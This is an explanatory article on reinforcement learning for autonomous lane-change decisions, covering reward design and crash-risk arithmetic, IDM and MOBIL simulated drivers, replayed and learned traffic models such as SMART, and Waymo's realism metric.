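# Reinforcement Learning for Lane-Change Decisions: Human-Like Simulated Traffic and Hand-Written Rewards

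## How a lane change is set up as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each moment the program takes in a description of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, training shifts it towards actions that score higher. It has to discover good behaviour for itself, whereas a supervised-learning program studies examples of good and bad behaviour, as Aradi explains in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Researchers have tried the method on many driving tasks, from keeping a lane to merging from a ramp. Changing lanes on a motorway is an attractive task because the road is simple and almost all the difficulty comes from the other drivers. It also matters for safety, since *A Reinforcement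 Learning Based Approach for Automated Lane Change Maneuvers* (Wang, Chan and de La Fortelle, 2018) cites an estimate that lane changes cause around 10 per cent of freeway crashes.

A driver changing lanes must decide whether to leave the present lane, which gap between two cars in the next lane to aim for, and how to steer, accelerate and brake to get into it. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the function that maps what the vehicle observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Research systems rarely use the policy for all three decisions, and ordinary control software handles the rest. Two papers on "learning to change lanes" may therefore be about quite different skills.

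### Which decisions the policy makes

Wang and colleagues trained a policy that controls only the steering, by learning how sharply to change the rate at which the car turns. A separate module issues the command to change lanes, another checks that the gap is large enough and can abort the manoeuvre, and a standard car-following formula sets the speed. Mirchevska, Hügle and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways*, applied learning to a higher-level decision, the choice of gap. Their trajectory planner works out which surrounding gaps the car can reach safely within six seconds, the policy picks one, and the planner drives the car into it.

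More often the policy chooses from a short list of manoeuvres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses five: go faster, hold speed, go slower, change left and change right. The default vehicle control of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, carries out the chosen one. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) uses eight for a heavy truck, including three settings for the time gap to the vehicle in front. In all seven layered designs that *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups together, the upper layer chooses among a few discrete manoeuvres and the lower layer is a continuous controller.

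Mirchevska and colleagues point out that a small, fixed set of actions speeds up learning, but that the lane changes in it usually take a fixed time, which looks unnatural in tight traffic. Direct control of the steering wheel and pedals removes that limit but requires far more training, because long sequences of good small movements have to occur by chance before they bring any reward.

### States, actions and rewards on a four-lane road

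One small task can illustrate all the definitions. Highway-env is a widely used open-source simulator in which a car drives along a straight motorway among other cars. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining the habits of trained policies, introduces HighJax, a much faster reimplementation of highway-env. The road has four lanes, and fifty other vehicles start ahead of the ego vehicle, which is the one the policy controls.

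The *state* is the complete situation at one time step: where every vehicle is, how fast it is moving, which lane it is heading for. The policy sees only part of this, a table with one row for the ego vehicle and one for each of the four closest vehicles ahead, giving position and velocity along and across the road. The design reserves no row for a car coming up from behind in the next lane, which a human driver would look for in the mirror. (Yan and colleagues do include the nearest vehicle behind in each lane.)

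The *action* is LEFT, RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER or IDLE. Each action changes or keeps a target lane and a target speed of 20, 25 or 30 m/s (roughly 70 to 110 km/h). Two simple controllers then steer and accelerate towards the targets, making fifteen small corrections per time step. In terms of the three decisions, the policy decides whether to change lanes, the controllers decide how to steer, and the choice of gap depends on when the policy outputs LEFT. No component blocks a badly timed lane change, and Rachum and colleagues show several situations in which LEFT or RIGHT leads to a crash two time steps later.

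The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. It covers the physics of the ego vehicle and the behaviour of the other fifty drivers, who here follow two hand-written rules, IDM for acceleration and MOBIL for lane changes. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem. Real traffic fits this form imperfectly because, as Aradi notes, the other drivers' intentions are hidden from the policy.

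Last comes the *reward*, the number that the policy receives at each time step. In this task it is

r = −1 × (collision) + 0.4 × (speed) + 0.1 × (lane)

The collision term is 1 in a time step with a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term rises linearly from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and stays at 0 below that range and 1 above it. The lane term rises by a third with each lane to the right, from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost.

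The reward encourages overtaking, although the formula has no term for it. Moving one lane to the left lowers the reward by 0.033 per time step, and each extra metre per second raises it by 0.04. Once the car has changed lanes, its reward is therefore higher than before if it can drive about 0.8 m/s faster. This gives a policy stuck behind a slow truck a good incentive to pull out. The incentive to move back after passing the truck is weaker.

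### What a crash costs

Driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 adds 0.4 to the reward at each time step, so two and a half time steps at the higher speed offset the entire penalty for a collision. If that penalty were the only deterrent, the reward would give the policy little incentive to avoid collisions.

It is not the only deterrent, because in HighJax a collision ends the episode, as a single simulated drive is called. After a crash there is no more reward to collect. How much that matters depends on the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. The policy does not try to maximise the next reward but the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the drive, in which each later step is multiplied by γ once more:

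G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The training program published with HighJax sets the discount factor γ to 0.95 by default, so a reward about thirteen steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. A car driving at 30 m/s in the rightmost lane receives 0.5 per step, and its discounted future reward is 0.95 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 9.5. If it crashes, it loses that 9.5 and receives a penalty of 1. The deep Q-learning example on the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* page for highway-env sets γ to 0.8. A reward then counts for half after only three steps, and the lost future reward falls to 2. A car driving at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane receives nothing per step, so a crash brings only the penalty.

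By default, the original highway-env rescales the reward to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 1.5, as the Farama Foundation's source code shows. The car then earns at least two thirds of a point for every time step it stays on the road without crashing. Scaling rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but shifting them can change it when a crash can end the episode. The developers write on the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page that neither changes the best policy, though they partly acknowledge the problem in the next sentence, where they forbid negative rewards because a policy might crash early to escape them.

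A simple comparison gives a sense of the size of the effect. Take one car that drives at 20 m/s in the rightmost lane and never crashes, and another that drives at 30 m/s in the same lane and crashes with probability p at each time step. Without a time limit, the expected return of the cautious car is 0.1 / (1 − γ), and that of the fast car is (0.5 − p) / (1 − γ(1 − p)). Setting the two equal gives the crash risk at which the reward makes no distinction between them:

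| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as written | 13.8% per step | 28.6% per step |
| Reward rescaled to 0–1 | 1.8% per step | 7.4% per step |

At highway-env's default of one decision per second, even a 1.8 per cent risk means a crash about once a minute. No real policy faces quite this choice, since traffic rarely lets a car hold 30 m/s in the right-hand lane. Still, the tolerated risk differs by a factor of more than fifteen across the four cells, although the weights on collision, speed and lane are the same in all of them. Without the termination rule and discount factor, a reader can tell little from a reward formula about how safe the resulting policy will be.

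### How training improves a policy

Most of the work on lane changes uses one of two families of method.

Value-based methods learn to predict how good each action is. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted return to expect from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates these values, and the policy is to take the action with the highest one. The estimates start out random, and training improves them by comparing them with what happens next. Suppose the network estimates the Q-value of LEFT at 4.0. The car moves left and earns a reward of 0.3, and the best Q-value in the new situation is 4.5. With γ at 0.95, a better estimate for LEFT, called the target, is 0.3 + 0.95 × 4.5, or about 4.6, so training raises the 4.0 slightly. If the car had crashed, the target would have been just the reward for that step, between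 −1 and −0.5, because no rewards follow a crash. Yan and colleagues describe three usual additions. A buffer stores past experience so that training can draw on it in mixed order. A second copy of the network, updated more slowly, is used to compute the targets, so that they change more slowly than the estimates being trained. The car also occasionally takes a random action so that it keeps exploring.

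Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, such as 20 per cent for LEFT and 50 per cent for IDLE, and the simulator samples from these. After a batch of drives, training compares the return that followed each action with the return that a second network predicted for that situation. The difference is the *advantage*. If LEFT brought 7.5 where the prediction was 6, its advantage is 1.5, and training makes LEFT somewhat more likely in similar situations; a negative advantage makes it less likely. The method averages over many drives because a good return on one may just be due to favourable traffic. *Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, which both Pathare and colleagues and Rachum and colleagues use, also limits how far the policy may move in one update, so that a single misleading batch cannot ruin it. Unlike DQN, which can go on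 learning from old drives, PPO needs fresh ones from the current policy after every round.

Rachum and colleagues describe one PPO run on the four-lane task that matches the arithmetic above. Over the first million time steps, the policy learned to slow down and stay in the rightmost lane, and survival rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, it kept to the right more consistently and survival had reached 0.85. The policy then learned to speed up, which made it crash more often but still raised its return, because the extra speed added more to the return than the extra crashes took away. The policy was still getting better at the task as the reward defined it, so the increase in crashes was not a failure of learning.

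### Why the learning happens in simulation

A survival figure of 0.04 is tolerable only in a simulator. Yan and colleagues call trial-and-error exploration "fundamentally at odds" with putting such a vehicle on the road. Mirchevska and colleagues, two of them at BMW, say that learning online in real traffic is "out of the question" and suggest training on data collected beforehand from human-driven fleets. But for their own experiments they used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They gathered about 500,000 transitions, or 150 hours of driving, with the car choosing at random among the gaps the planner had classified as safe.

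Even if nobody got hurt, the amount of driving needed for training would be a problem. The HighJax developers' command for reproducing their run specifies 300 rounds of 128 drives, each up to 400 steps long, or up to about 15 million steps in total. At one second per step, that is close to six months of driving day and night. The amount varies greatly with the task. The Farama Foundation's DQN example takes 20,000 steps on a smaller road with twenty other vehicles, and finishes in about 25 minutes on a laptop. Policies that learn from camera images need much more, and Aradi mentions runs of 1.5 million and 100 million steps. Large self-play runs, in which copies of the policy also drive the surrounding cars, take billions of steps.

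Numbers like these make fast simulation important. According to Aradi, a moderately detailed model of the vehicle's own dynamics takes 10 to 50 times as long to compute as the simplest one, and a detailed model with realistic tyres takes 100 to 300 times as long. Aradi gives this as the main reason researchers in the field settle for simple models. Models of the other drivers are presumably kept simple for the same reason. A formula that turns a gap and two speeds into an acceleration takes very little computation, even when it is evaluated fifty times per step.

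The policy learns how other drivers behave only from those formulas. Wang and colleagues give the example that one driver who sees a turn signal in the next lane slows down to let the car in, while another accelerates to shut it out. If the simulated drivers only do one of these, the policy will learn to rely on it. Good driving is likewise defined entirely by the reward, and the one above has no term for comfort, the distance to the car in front, or forcing the driver behind to brake.

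The two dependencies are also linked. The highway-env developers call choosing a reward that yields realistic driving "a challenging problem, that we do not address", and they deliberately leave out a term for safe distance. They expect the policy to keep its distance anyway, because the car in front might brake at any time. This works only if the simulated car in front sometimes brakes hard. Otherwise, following closely doesn't reduce the reward in training, and the policy doesn't learn to keep its distance.

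## What human-like traffic means, and what rule-based and replayed drivers lack

*Behavioural fidelity* is how closely simulated drivers' actions and reactions match those of human drivers. A simulator can be poor in this respect but excellent in others. Several early projects trained driving policies in racing games and Grand Theft Auto V. Ye, Zhang and Sun (2018), in *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning*, objected that such games show convincing cars and roads but do not really simulate traffic flow. They trained in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator, instead.

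A research simulator can have the same gap. *Safe Decision-making for Lane-change of Autonomous Vehicles via Human Demonstration-aided Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses CARLA, which can render camera images, but the fifteen cars around the ego vehicle set their speed with IDM, the same short formula as in highway-env. nuPlan is the opposite case. This test bench for driving programs, built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, renders no images, but researchers have added some of the most lifelike simulated drivers to it.

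### Three meanings of "human-like"

Traffic can be human-like statistically, meaning that its speeds, gaps and lane changes have the same distribution as in recordings of real roads. It can also be human-like in its reactions, meaning that the other drivers respond as people would when the ego vehicle does something nobody did in the recording. Finally, a car can be human-like in that people can predict it, because it does what they expect of a car in its position.

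These properties don't always go together. In *Development of A Stochastic Traffic Environment with Generative Time-Series Models*, Ozturk, Gunel and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded on American roads, and used it to move the cars around a vehicle controlled by a lane-changing policy. The network took in only the last 0.8 seconds of movement, which was too short to learn a whole lane change, so they added lane changes by a separate rule. The probability that a car changes lanes grows with the time since its last change, at a rate taken from the recordings. Cars therefore change lanes about as often as real ones, but the rule doesn't take the surrounding cars into account, so a car stuck behind a truck is no more likely to move over than one with no reason to.

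Predictability can also conflict with statistical realism. If every simulated driver signalled for exactly five seconds before changing lanes, people could predict the traffic very easily, but it would not resemble any recording of real traffic. A faithful copy of real traffic has to include some drivers who swerve into another lane without signalling.

For training by trial and error, the simulated drivers' reactions matter most, because much of what the policy does is not in any recording of real drivers. Statistical similarity to real traffic determines how often the policy meets each kind of driver. Predictability matters mainly for the ego vehicle, because the people around it have to anticipate its movements.

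In other respects the ego vehicle doesn't need to drive like a person. It can be better than many human drivers by never speeding or tailgating, but it still needs to practise among drivers who do. Ye and colleagues want a policy that can outperform humans, and they argue that imitation would limit it to the skill of the drivers it copied. But they also write that the other drivers in the training environment should be experts, or at least good, so that the policy has good examples to learn from. Ozturk and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that real drivers make mistakes and hesitate during lane changes, and that a policy trained among flawless cars cannot anticipate this. Their argument fits reinforcement learning better, because the policy learns from what happens when it drives near other cars, not by copying them, and it will meet some bad drivers on a real road.

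### How IDM and MOBIL drivers decide

IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car in front and the speed of that car. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, give it in this form:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

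s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

The formula starts from the car's maximum acceleration, a, and reduces it through two terms. The first, (v/v₀)^δ, compares the car's speed v with the driver's desired speed v₀. With δ at its usual value of 4, a car on an empty road accelerates at 94 per cent of its maximum when it is at half the desired speed, and stops accelerating when it reaches v₀.

The other reduction, (s\*/s)², compares the actual gap s with the desired gap s\*. If the gap is half the desired length, this term equals 4 and the car brakes at 3a or more. The desired gap has three parts: a minimum distance s₀ kept even in stationary traffic, the distance the car covers in a time gap T, and an allowance for the closing speed Δv, which is the car's own speed minus that of the car in front. The allowance is larger for drivers with a smaller b. Lin and colleagues call b the maximum deceleration,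 but Ozturk and colleagues' term, desired deceleration, is more accurate because the formula can produce much harder braking than b.

When a vehicle cuts in, the formula can produce much harder braking than is needed to avoid a collision. Ozturk and colleagues set a to 0.7 m/s², b to 1.7 m/s², T to 1.6 seconds and s₀ to 2 metres. With these settings, a driver whose desired speed is 25 m/s settles about 44 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle then moves in 15 metres ahead at 15 m/s, the desired gap jumps to about 80 metres and the formula gives a deceleration of 19.4 m/s². That is roughly twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road, though just within Ozturk and colleagues' limit of 20 m/s². Steady braking at 0.83 m/s² would have avoided contact. A person would probably brake moderately and accept a short gap for a while.

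MOBIL (minimising overall braking induced by lane changes) is a 2007 rule by Kesting, Treiber and Helbing that decides when a simulated driver changes lanes. For each possible change, the simulator uses a car-following formula such as IDM to calculate the accelerations of three cars, with and without the change: the car that would move, the *new follower* that would end up behind it, and the *old follower* now behind it. The change must then pass two tests.

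The *safety criterion* is that the new follower must not have to brake harder than a fixed limit, which Ozturk and colleagues set at 4 m/s². The *incentive criterion* is

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

where each gain is the acceleration with the change minus the acceleration without it, so that a loss counts as negative. The politeness factor p says how much the driver cares about the other two. A small threshold stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial advantage.

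Suppose a driver would gain 0.8 m/s² of acceleration by changing lanes, the new follower would lose 1.2, the old follower would gain 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. Together the two followers lose 1.0. With a politeness of 0.3, the net gain is 0.8 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the driver changes lanes if the safety criterion allows it. With a politeness of 1, the net gain is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the driver stays. The decision changes at a politeness of 0.7. The calculation includes the new follower's loss, but the new follower makes no decision, and IDM makes it brake once the other car has moved over.

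Research on learned lane changes commonly used these two rules to control the surrounding traffic. Ozturk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most existing work assumed surrounding vehicles driven by rules such as IDM and MOBIL, and Rachum and colleagues still used both in 2026. Some studies used only the car-following rule. In *Driving Decision and Control for Automated Lane Change Behavior* (2019), Shi, Wang and colleagues simulate other cars that follow IDM and always stay in their lane. They also warn that surrounding vehicles may be highly unpredictable and give the example of sudden overtaking, which their simulated cars cannot do. Wu and colleagues let the other cars change lanes, but controlled them with CARLA's built-in traffic manager.

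### What a policy can exploit, and what it never meets

When the ego vehicle pulls out 15 metres in front of a faster car, an IDM follower always starts braking in the next time step, as hard as necessary. The ego vehicle avoids the collision penalty and may gain speed, so training raises the estimated value of pulling out in such situations. After enough repetitions, the policy will treat that gap as usable. On a real road, whether the gap is usable depends on whether the driver behind is looking ahead, how quickly they react and whether they are willing to give way.

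In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan with cars driven by SMART, a neural network they had trained on recorded traffic to predict how each car will move next. Planners' scores for collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort fell most. Scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit, which depend less on other drivers, changed little. The researchers conclude that IDM traffic can inflate scores because its cars leave large gaps and yield early.

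Other behaviour is missing from IDM and MOBIL traffic altogether. Drivers never speed up to shut another car out, the refusal to yield that Wang and colleagues described, because IDM has no term for cars in other lanes. They also never drift towards the lane marking, hesitate and return, because no rule makes them do so. MOBIL's safety criterion rules out the worst sudden cut-ins. A policy trained in such traffic has no chance to learn when to back out of a lane change, or how much room to leave a driver who might swerve in front of it.

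Because IDM cars ignore other lanes, they can also make the traffic unrealistically difficult. An IDM car does not respond to a vehicle moving into its lane until that vehicle counts as the one in front, and then it brakes abruptly or too late. When IDM controlled the ego vehicle as well, Hagedorn and colleagues saw cars collide because neither side took account of the adjacent lane. In scenes with a lot of interaction between lanes, switching the traffic from IDM to SMART raised the score of the same IDM-driven ego vehicle by up to 12 per cent. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) let one driving program interact with several kinds of traffic for eight seconds at a time. The collision rate with the ego vehicle was 2.33 per cent for IDM cars and 1.45 per cent for the learned cars they recommend.

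### Recorded drivers who cannot react

Log replay avoids hand-written rules by moving the other cars along the paths that real cars took. The nuPlan benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), offers both replayed traffic and IDM cars that follow the centre of their lane. Its developers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive, reasoning that both are often uncooperative and hard to model.

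Replayed traffic scores perfectly on statistical similarity as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded driver did, because every speed, gap and lane change in it is real. When the ego vehicle does anything else, the other cars do not react, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) notes. In the earlier example, where the IDM follower braked impossibly hard, a replayed follower 15 metres behind and 5 m/s faster would not brake at all and would hit the ego vehicle after three seconds.

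The recorded drivers reacted to the person driving the ego car during the recording. If a driver slowed down to let that person in, the replayed car slows down at the same place even if the policy stays in its lane. If the policy tries to merge ten seconds earlier, no car makes room. A policy trained in this traffic can learn where gaps will open in a particular recording, but not that its own movements could open one.

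In nuPlan, the score of a *planner*, the program that drives the ego vehicle, changes noticeably with the kind of traffic. Each test lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and time to collision. The score drops to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. On a standard set of scenes, Hagedorn and colleagues report that the human driver's recorded path scores 94 in replayed traffic, 80 in IDM traffic and 76 in SMART traffic. The path is the same in all three, and it scores highest among the cars the driver originally responded to.

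Planners that learn by imitating recordings show a similar drop. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, a neural network that generates paths like those of human drivers, scores 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in IDM traffic. It reports almost equal scores, 91.3 and 90.6, for its own planner, also called CaRL, which learned by reinforcement learning inside nuPlan's simulator.

### A lane-change policy tested in unfamiliar traffic

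Lin and colleagues tested how a lane-change policy performs in traffic unlike its training traffic. They trained policies on a straight two-lane road in the traffic simulator SUMO, where IDM controlled the surrounding cars' speed and SUMO's own rule controlled their lane changes. In one version, all cars had the default settings. In the randomised version, each car had its own desired speed, time gap, acceleration limits, readiness to change lanes and tolerance for small gaps. A third kind of traffic came from LimSim, a simulator in which each car near the ego vehicle plans several possible paths every half second and takes the one with the least combined risk, discomfort and delay. Each cell below gives the percentage of 1,000 test drives without a collision.

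| Tested in | Trained in default traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| LimSim | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Randomised traffic | 80.4 | 89.0 | 99.4 |
| LimSim with 43% more cars arriving | 66.5 | not reported | 99.9 |

A perfect score in the default traffic gives little indication of the 80.4 and 66.5 further down the same column. In the last row, both the type of traffic and its density differ from training, so the table does not separate their effects. Greater density alone did not make the task too hard, since the policy trained in randomised traffic was also trained at the same low density and still avoided nearly all collisions.

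Lin and colleagues also removed one source of variety from the training traffic at a time. When all the cars in training had the same top speed, success in fully randomised traffic fell from 99.4 to 89.9 per cent. When they all had the same low eagerness to change lanes, success was 100 per cent, although the average reward fell. In this experiment, the policy needed practice with cars of different speeds to keep its success rate high, but not practice among eager lane-changers.

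The conditions were far from those on a real motorway. By default, the other cars drove at no more than 8.33 m/s (30 km/h), while the ego vehicle averaged about twice that speed in the LimSim tests and changed lanes instantaneously. LimSim's cars follow cost calculations rather than human examples. The study shows that a policy can depend heavily on the settings of its training traffic, but it does not show how any of the three policies would perform among human drivers. Ozturk and colleagues come closer to testing this by basing their traffic on NGSIM recordings, and they too report that a policy trained in such traffic generalises better than one trained among rule-driven cars.

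### The same planners in IDM and learned traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues ran thirteen existing planners in nuPlan, first with IDM cars and then with SMART cars. On the standard scenes, twelve scored lower in SMART traffic and one scored the same. Planners based purely on imitation lost 5.2 points on average, while rule-based planners lost 2.0. CaRL fell only from 93 to 90 and came first, so training among IDM cars seems to have done it little harm in ordinary traffic.

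The results were different for lane changes in heavy traffic. The researchers used thirty scenes, ten at each of three traffic densities, in which the ego vehicle has to change lanes to follow its route.

| Planner | Low density, IDM → SMART | Medium density, IDM → SMART | High density, IDM → SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
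| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |

Hagedorn and colleagues take CaRL's fall from 66 to 29 as a sign that it is sensitive to the traffic it trained in. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate this cause. PlanTF lost almost as much, although it learned from recordings rather than in IDM traffic, and two other imitation-based planners fell from 61 to 0. The researchers also report that at high density the SMART cars often left no room for a lane change, and that the rule-based planners did better partly because they did not attempt one. Each average covers only ten scenes, so a single scene that drops from a full score to zero lowers it by ten points.

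Peng and colleagues did almost the same experiment and got a different result. They replaced IDM with another learned model, which generates movements by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Both teams used nuPlan's set of especially hard scenes, and their scores for the drivers below are close in IDM traffic, so the disagreement must come mostly from the learned traffic.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Peng and colleagues: IDM → diffusion | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM → SMART |
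|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 → 86 | 69 → 64 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75 → 67 | 76 → 74 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60 → 73 | 59 → 58 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 69 → 76 | 68 → 63 |

Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed by nine points in the learned traffic of Peng and colleagues, but loses to it by eleven in that of Hagedorn and colleagues. Peng and colleagues conclude that testing in IDM traffic had hidden the strengths of learned planners, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that it had inflated nearly every planner's score.

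The first row suggests a reason. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle follow the learned model, and the rest replay the recording. The traffic therefore probably stays close to what was recorded, which helps the recorded human path and any planner trained to imitate such paths. SMART traffic can drift further from the recording.

The scoring may add to the effect. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some scoring rules reward closeness to the human recording, which penalizes planners that drive well in a different way. The bias exists even in IDM traffic and grows as the other cars become more reactive, because the recorded path becomes harder to follow. If so, planners in both studies lost some points for reasons unrelated to how well they drove.

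## Learned traffic agents and the measurement of realism

Simulated drivers trained on recordings can react to the ego vehicle without hand-written rules. SMART, the learned traffic model that Hagedorn and colleagues added to nuPlan, uses a method adapted from language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word.

### Driving as a sequence of tokens

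In traffic models, a token is a short piece of movement. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and groups similar ones to form a fixed vocabulary of typical movements, such as going straight at a certain speed or bearing slightly left while braking. It then rewrites each recorded trajectory as a sequence of tokens, choosing for every half-second the one that ends closest to where the vehicle really went. It also divides the map into tokens, each covering up to five metres of road.

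To predict a car's next token, SMART combines the car's earlier tokens with the road layout and the other road users within 50 metres. It outputs a probability p for every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises −log p for the token that matches what the human driver did. This loss is 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 3.0 when p is 0.05. Training a policy to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation is called *behavioural cloning*.

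To simulate traffic, the program draws one token at random for each road user according to these probabilities, moves everyone forward by half a second and repeats. Suppose a car is stuck behind a truck and the network gives a total probability of 20 per cent to tokens that steer it left. The car will start to pull out in about a fifth of simulations and stay behind the truck in the rest. A network that predicted a single average path might send the car along the lane marking, which hardly any driver does.

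Prediction takes under 10 milliseconds per step on average. At that speed, computing traffic for the 15 million seconds of driving in the HighJax training run would take about three and a half days without parallel processing, which is practical but far slower than IDM.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that shorter tokens make movements more precise but sequences longer and harder to handle. Eight seconds of traffic with 128 road users takes 2,048 half-second tokens or 10,240 tenth-second tokens. With half-second tokens, a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres before it can respond to anything new. SMART also draws the tokens for all road users independently within each step, so two cars can move into the same gap from opposite sides. Some other models, including Trajeglish, draw them one after another so that later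 choices can depend on earlier ones.

### Why small errors grow

Behavioural cloning has a weakness that appears only in *closed-loop* simulation, where each action changes what happens next. During training, the network predicts every token from a history that human drivers produced, but in simulation it has to predict from its own earlier output.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s gets a token that points one degree too far to the left. After half a second it is about 20 centimetres off its line. This is a small error, but the recordings may contain few drivers in quite that position, so the next prediction is a little less reliable and can add another error. Even if the heading error stays at one degree, the car is 3.5 metres off after eight seconds, roughly the width of a lane.

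*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in a prediction network trained only on recorded situations. The network scored 0.575 on the paper's measure of realism when it made a fresh prediction from its own output twice a second, but only 0.338 when it did so ten times a second, although more frequent updates ought to make traffic more responsive.

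Wu, Gao and colleagues tried to prepare SMART for such errors by replacing some training tokens with similar but slightly wrong ones. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, point out that this did not improve SMART's score on Waymo's data. They suspect that random errors differ too much from the ones the network makes itself.

Their alternative, CAT-K (closest among top K), is a form of *fine-tuning*, or further training of an already trained network. The network drives the simulated cars, but every half-second the program takes the network's K most probable tokens and picks the one that ends closest to the recorded position. The car therefore drifts in ways typical of the network, but not very far. The network is then trained to choose the token, out of the whole vocabulary, that would best bring the car back to the recorded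 path.

The restriction matters for lane changes. Suppose the recorded driver moved left, but the network's most probable token is to go straight. If the simulated car stayed in its lane for three seconds, the token leading back to the recording would be an abrupt swerve into the next lane, which is a bad example to learn from. CAT-K moves the car left from the start if moving left is among the K most probable tokens.

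After this fine-tuning, a version of SMART with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) outperformed one with 102 million. The method needs no reward function, but it only trains the network to recover from small departures, so it does little to prepare simulated drivers for an ego vehicle that behaves quite differently from the recorded one.

### How the realism meta-metric works

These comparisons use a score that Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, introduced with its Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. Montali and colleagues wanted traffic that yields more readily than replayed cars but less readily than IDM cars. They define realistic traffic as traffic that matches the full distribution of human behaviour. This match is hard to measure because each recorded scene shows only one of the many things that could have happened.

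The challenge measures realism by estimating how probable the recorded future is according to the model. An entrant receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. Ten times a second, the scoring program measures features of each road user, such as its speed and its distance to the nearest object and the road edge. For each feature, the program combines the values from all 32 simulations into a histogram and checks how common the recorded values are in it.

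Here is a simplified case for the speed of one car, with three speed ranges instead of the 20 in the actual metric:

| Speed | Share of simulated values | Share of recorded values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 m/s | 20% | 0% |
| 20 to 25 m/s | 60% | 75% |
| Above 25 m/s | 20% | 25% |

The recorded car spent six of the eight seconds in the middle range, where the simulated share is 0.6, and two in the top range, where it is 0.2. The score is the geometric mean of these shares over all the recorded time steps:

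0.6^0.75 × 0.2^0.25 ≈ 0.46

If all 32 futures copied the recording exactly, the simulated shares would be 75 and 25 per cent, and the score would rise only to 0.57. This is the highest score any distribution can get here, so even perfect traffic scores well below 1. If the simulated car instead drove between 20 and 25 m/s in every future, the score would drop to about 0.08. Without the small constant that the program adds to each range, it would be zero. The metric therefore penalises a model heavily for never reproducing something that a human did. The order of events does not affect the score, so a simulated car that drives fast at the start scores the same as one that drives fast at the end.

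The calculation is simpler for a yes-or-no feature. If a car collides in one of the 32 futures but not in the recording, its collision score is 31/32, or about 0.97.

The *realism meta-metric* is the weighted sum of these scores, averaged over all scenes. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights for 2025:

| Group | Features and weights |
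|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate (0.05 each) |
| Interactive | Collision (0.25), distance to nearest object (0.10), time to collision (0.10) |
| Map-related | Leaving the road (0.25), distance to road edge (0.05), running a red light (0.05) |

Waymo has changed its realism metric several times, so scores from different years are not comparable. The small version of SMART scored 0.66 under the 2023 rules and 0.76 under the 2024 rules.

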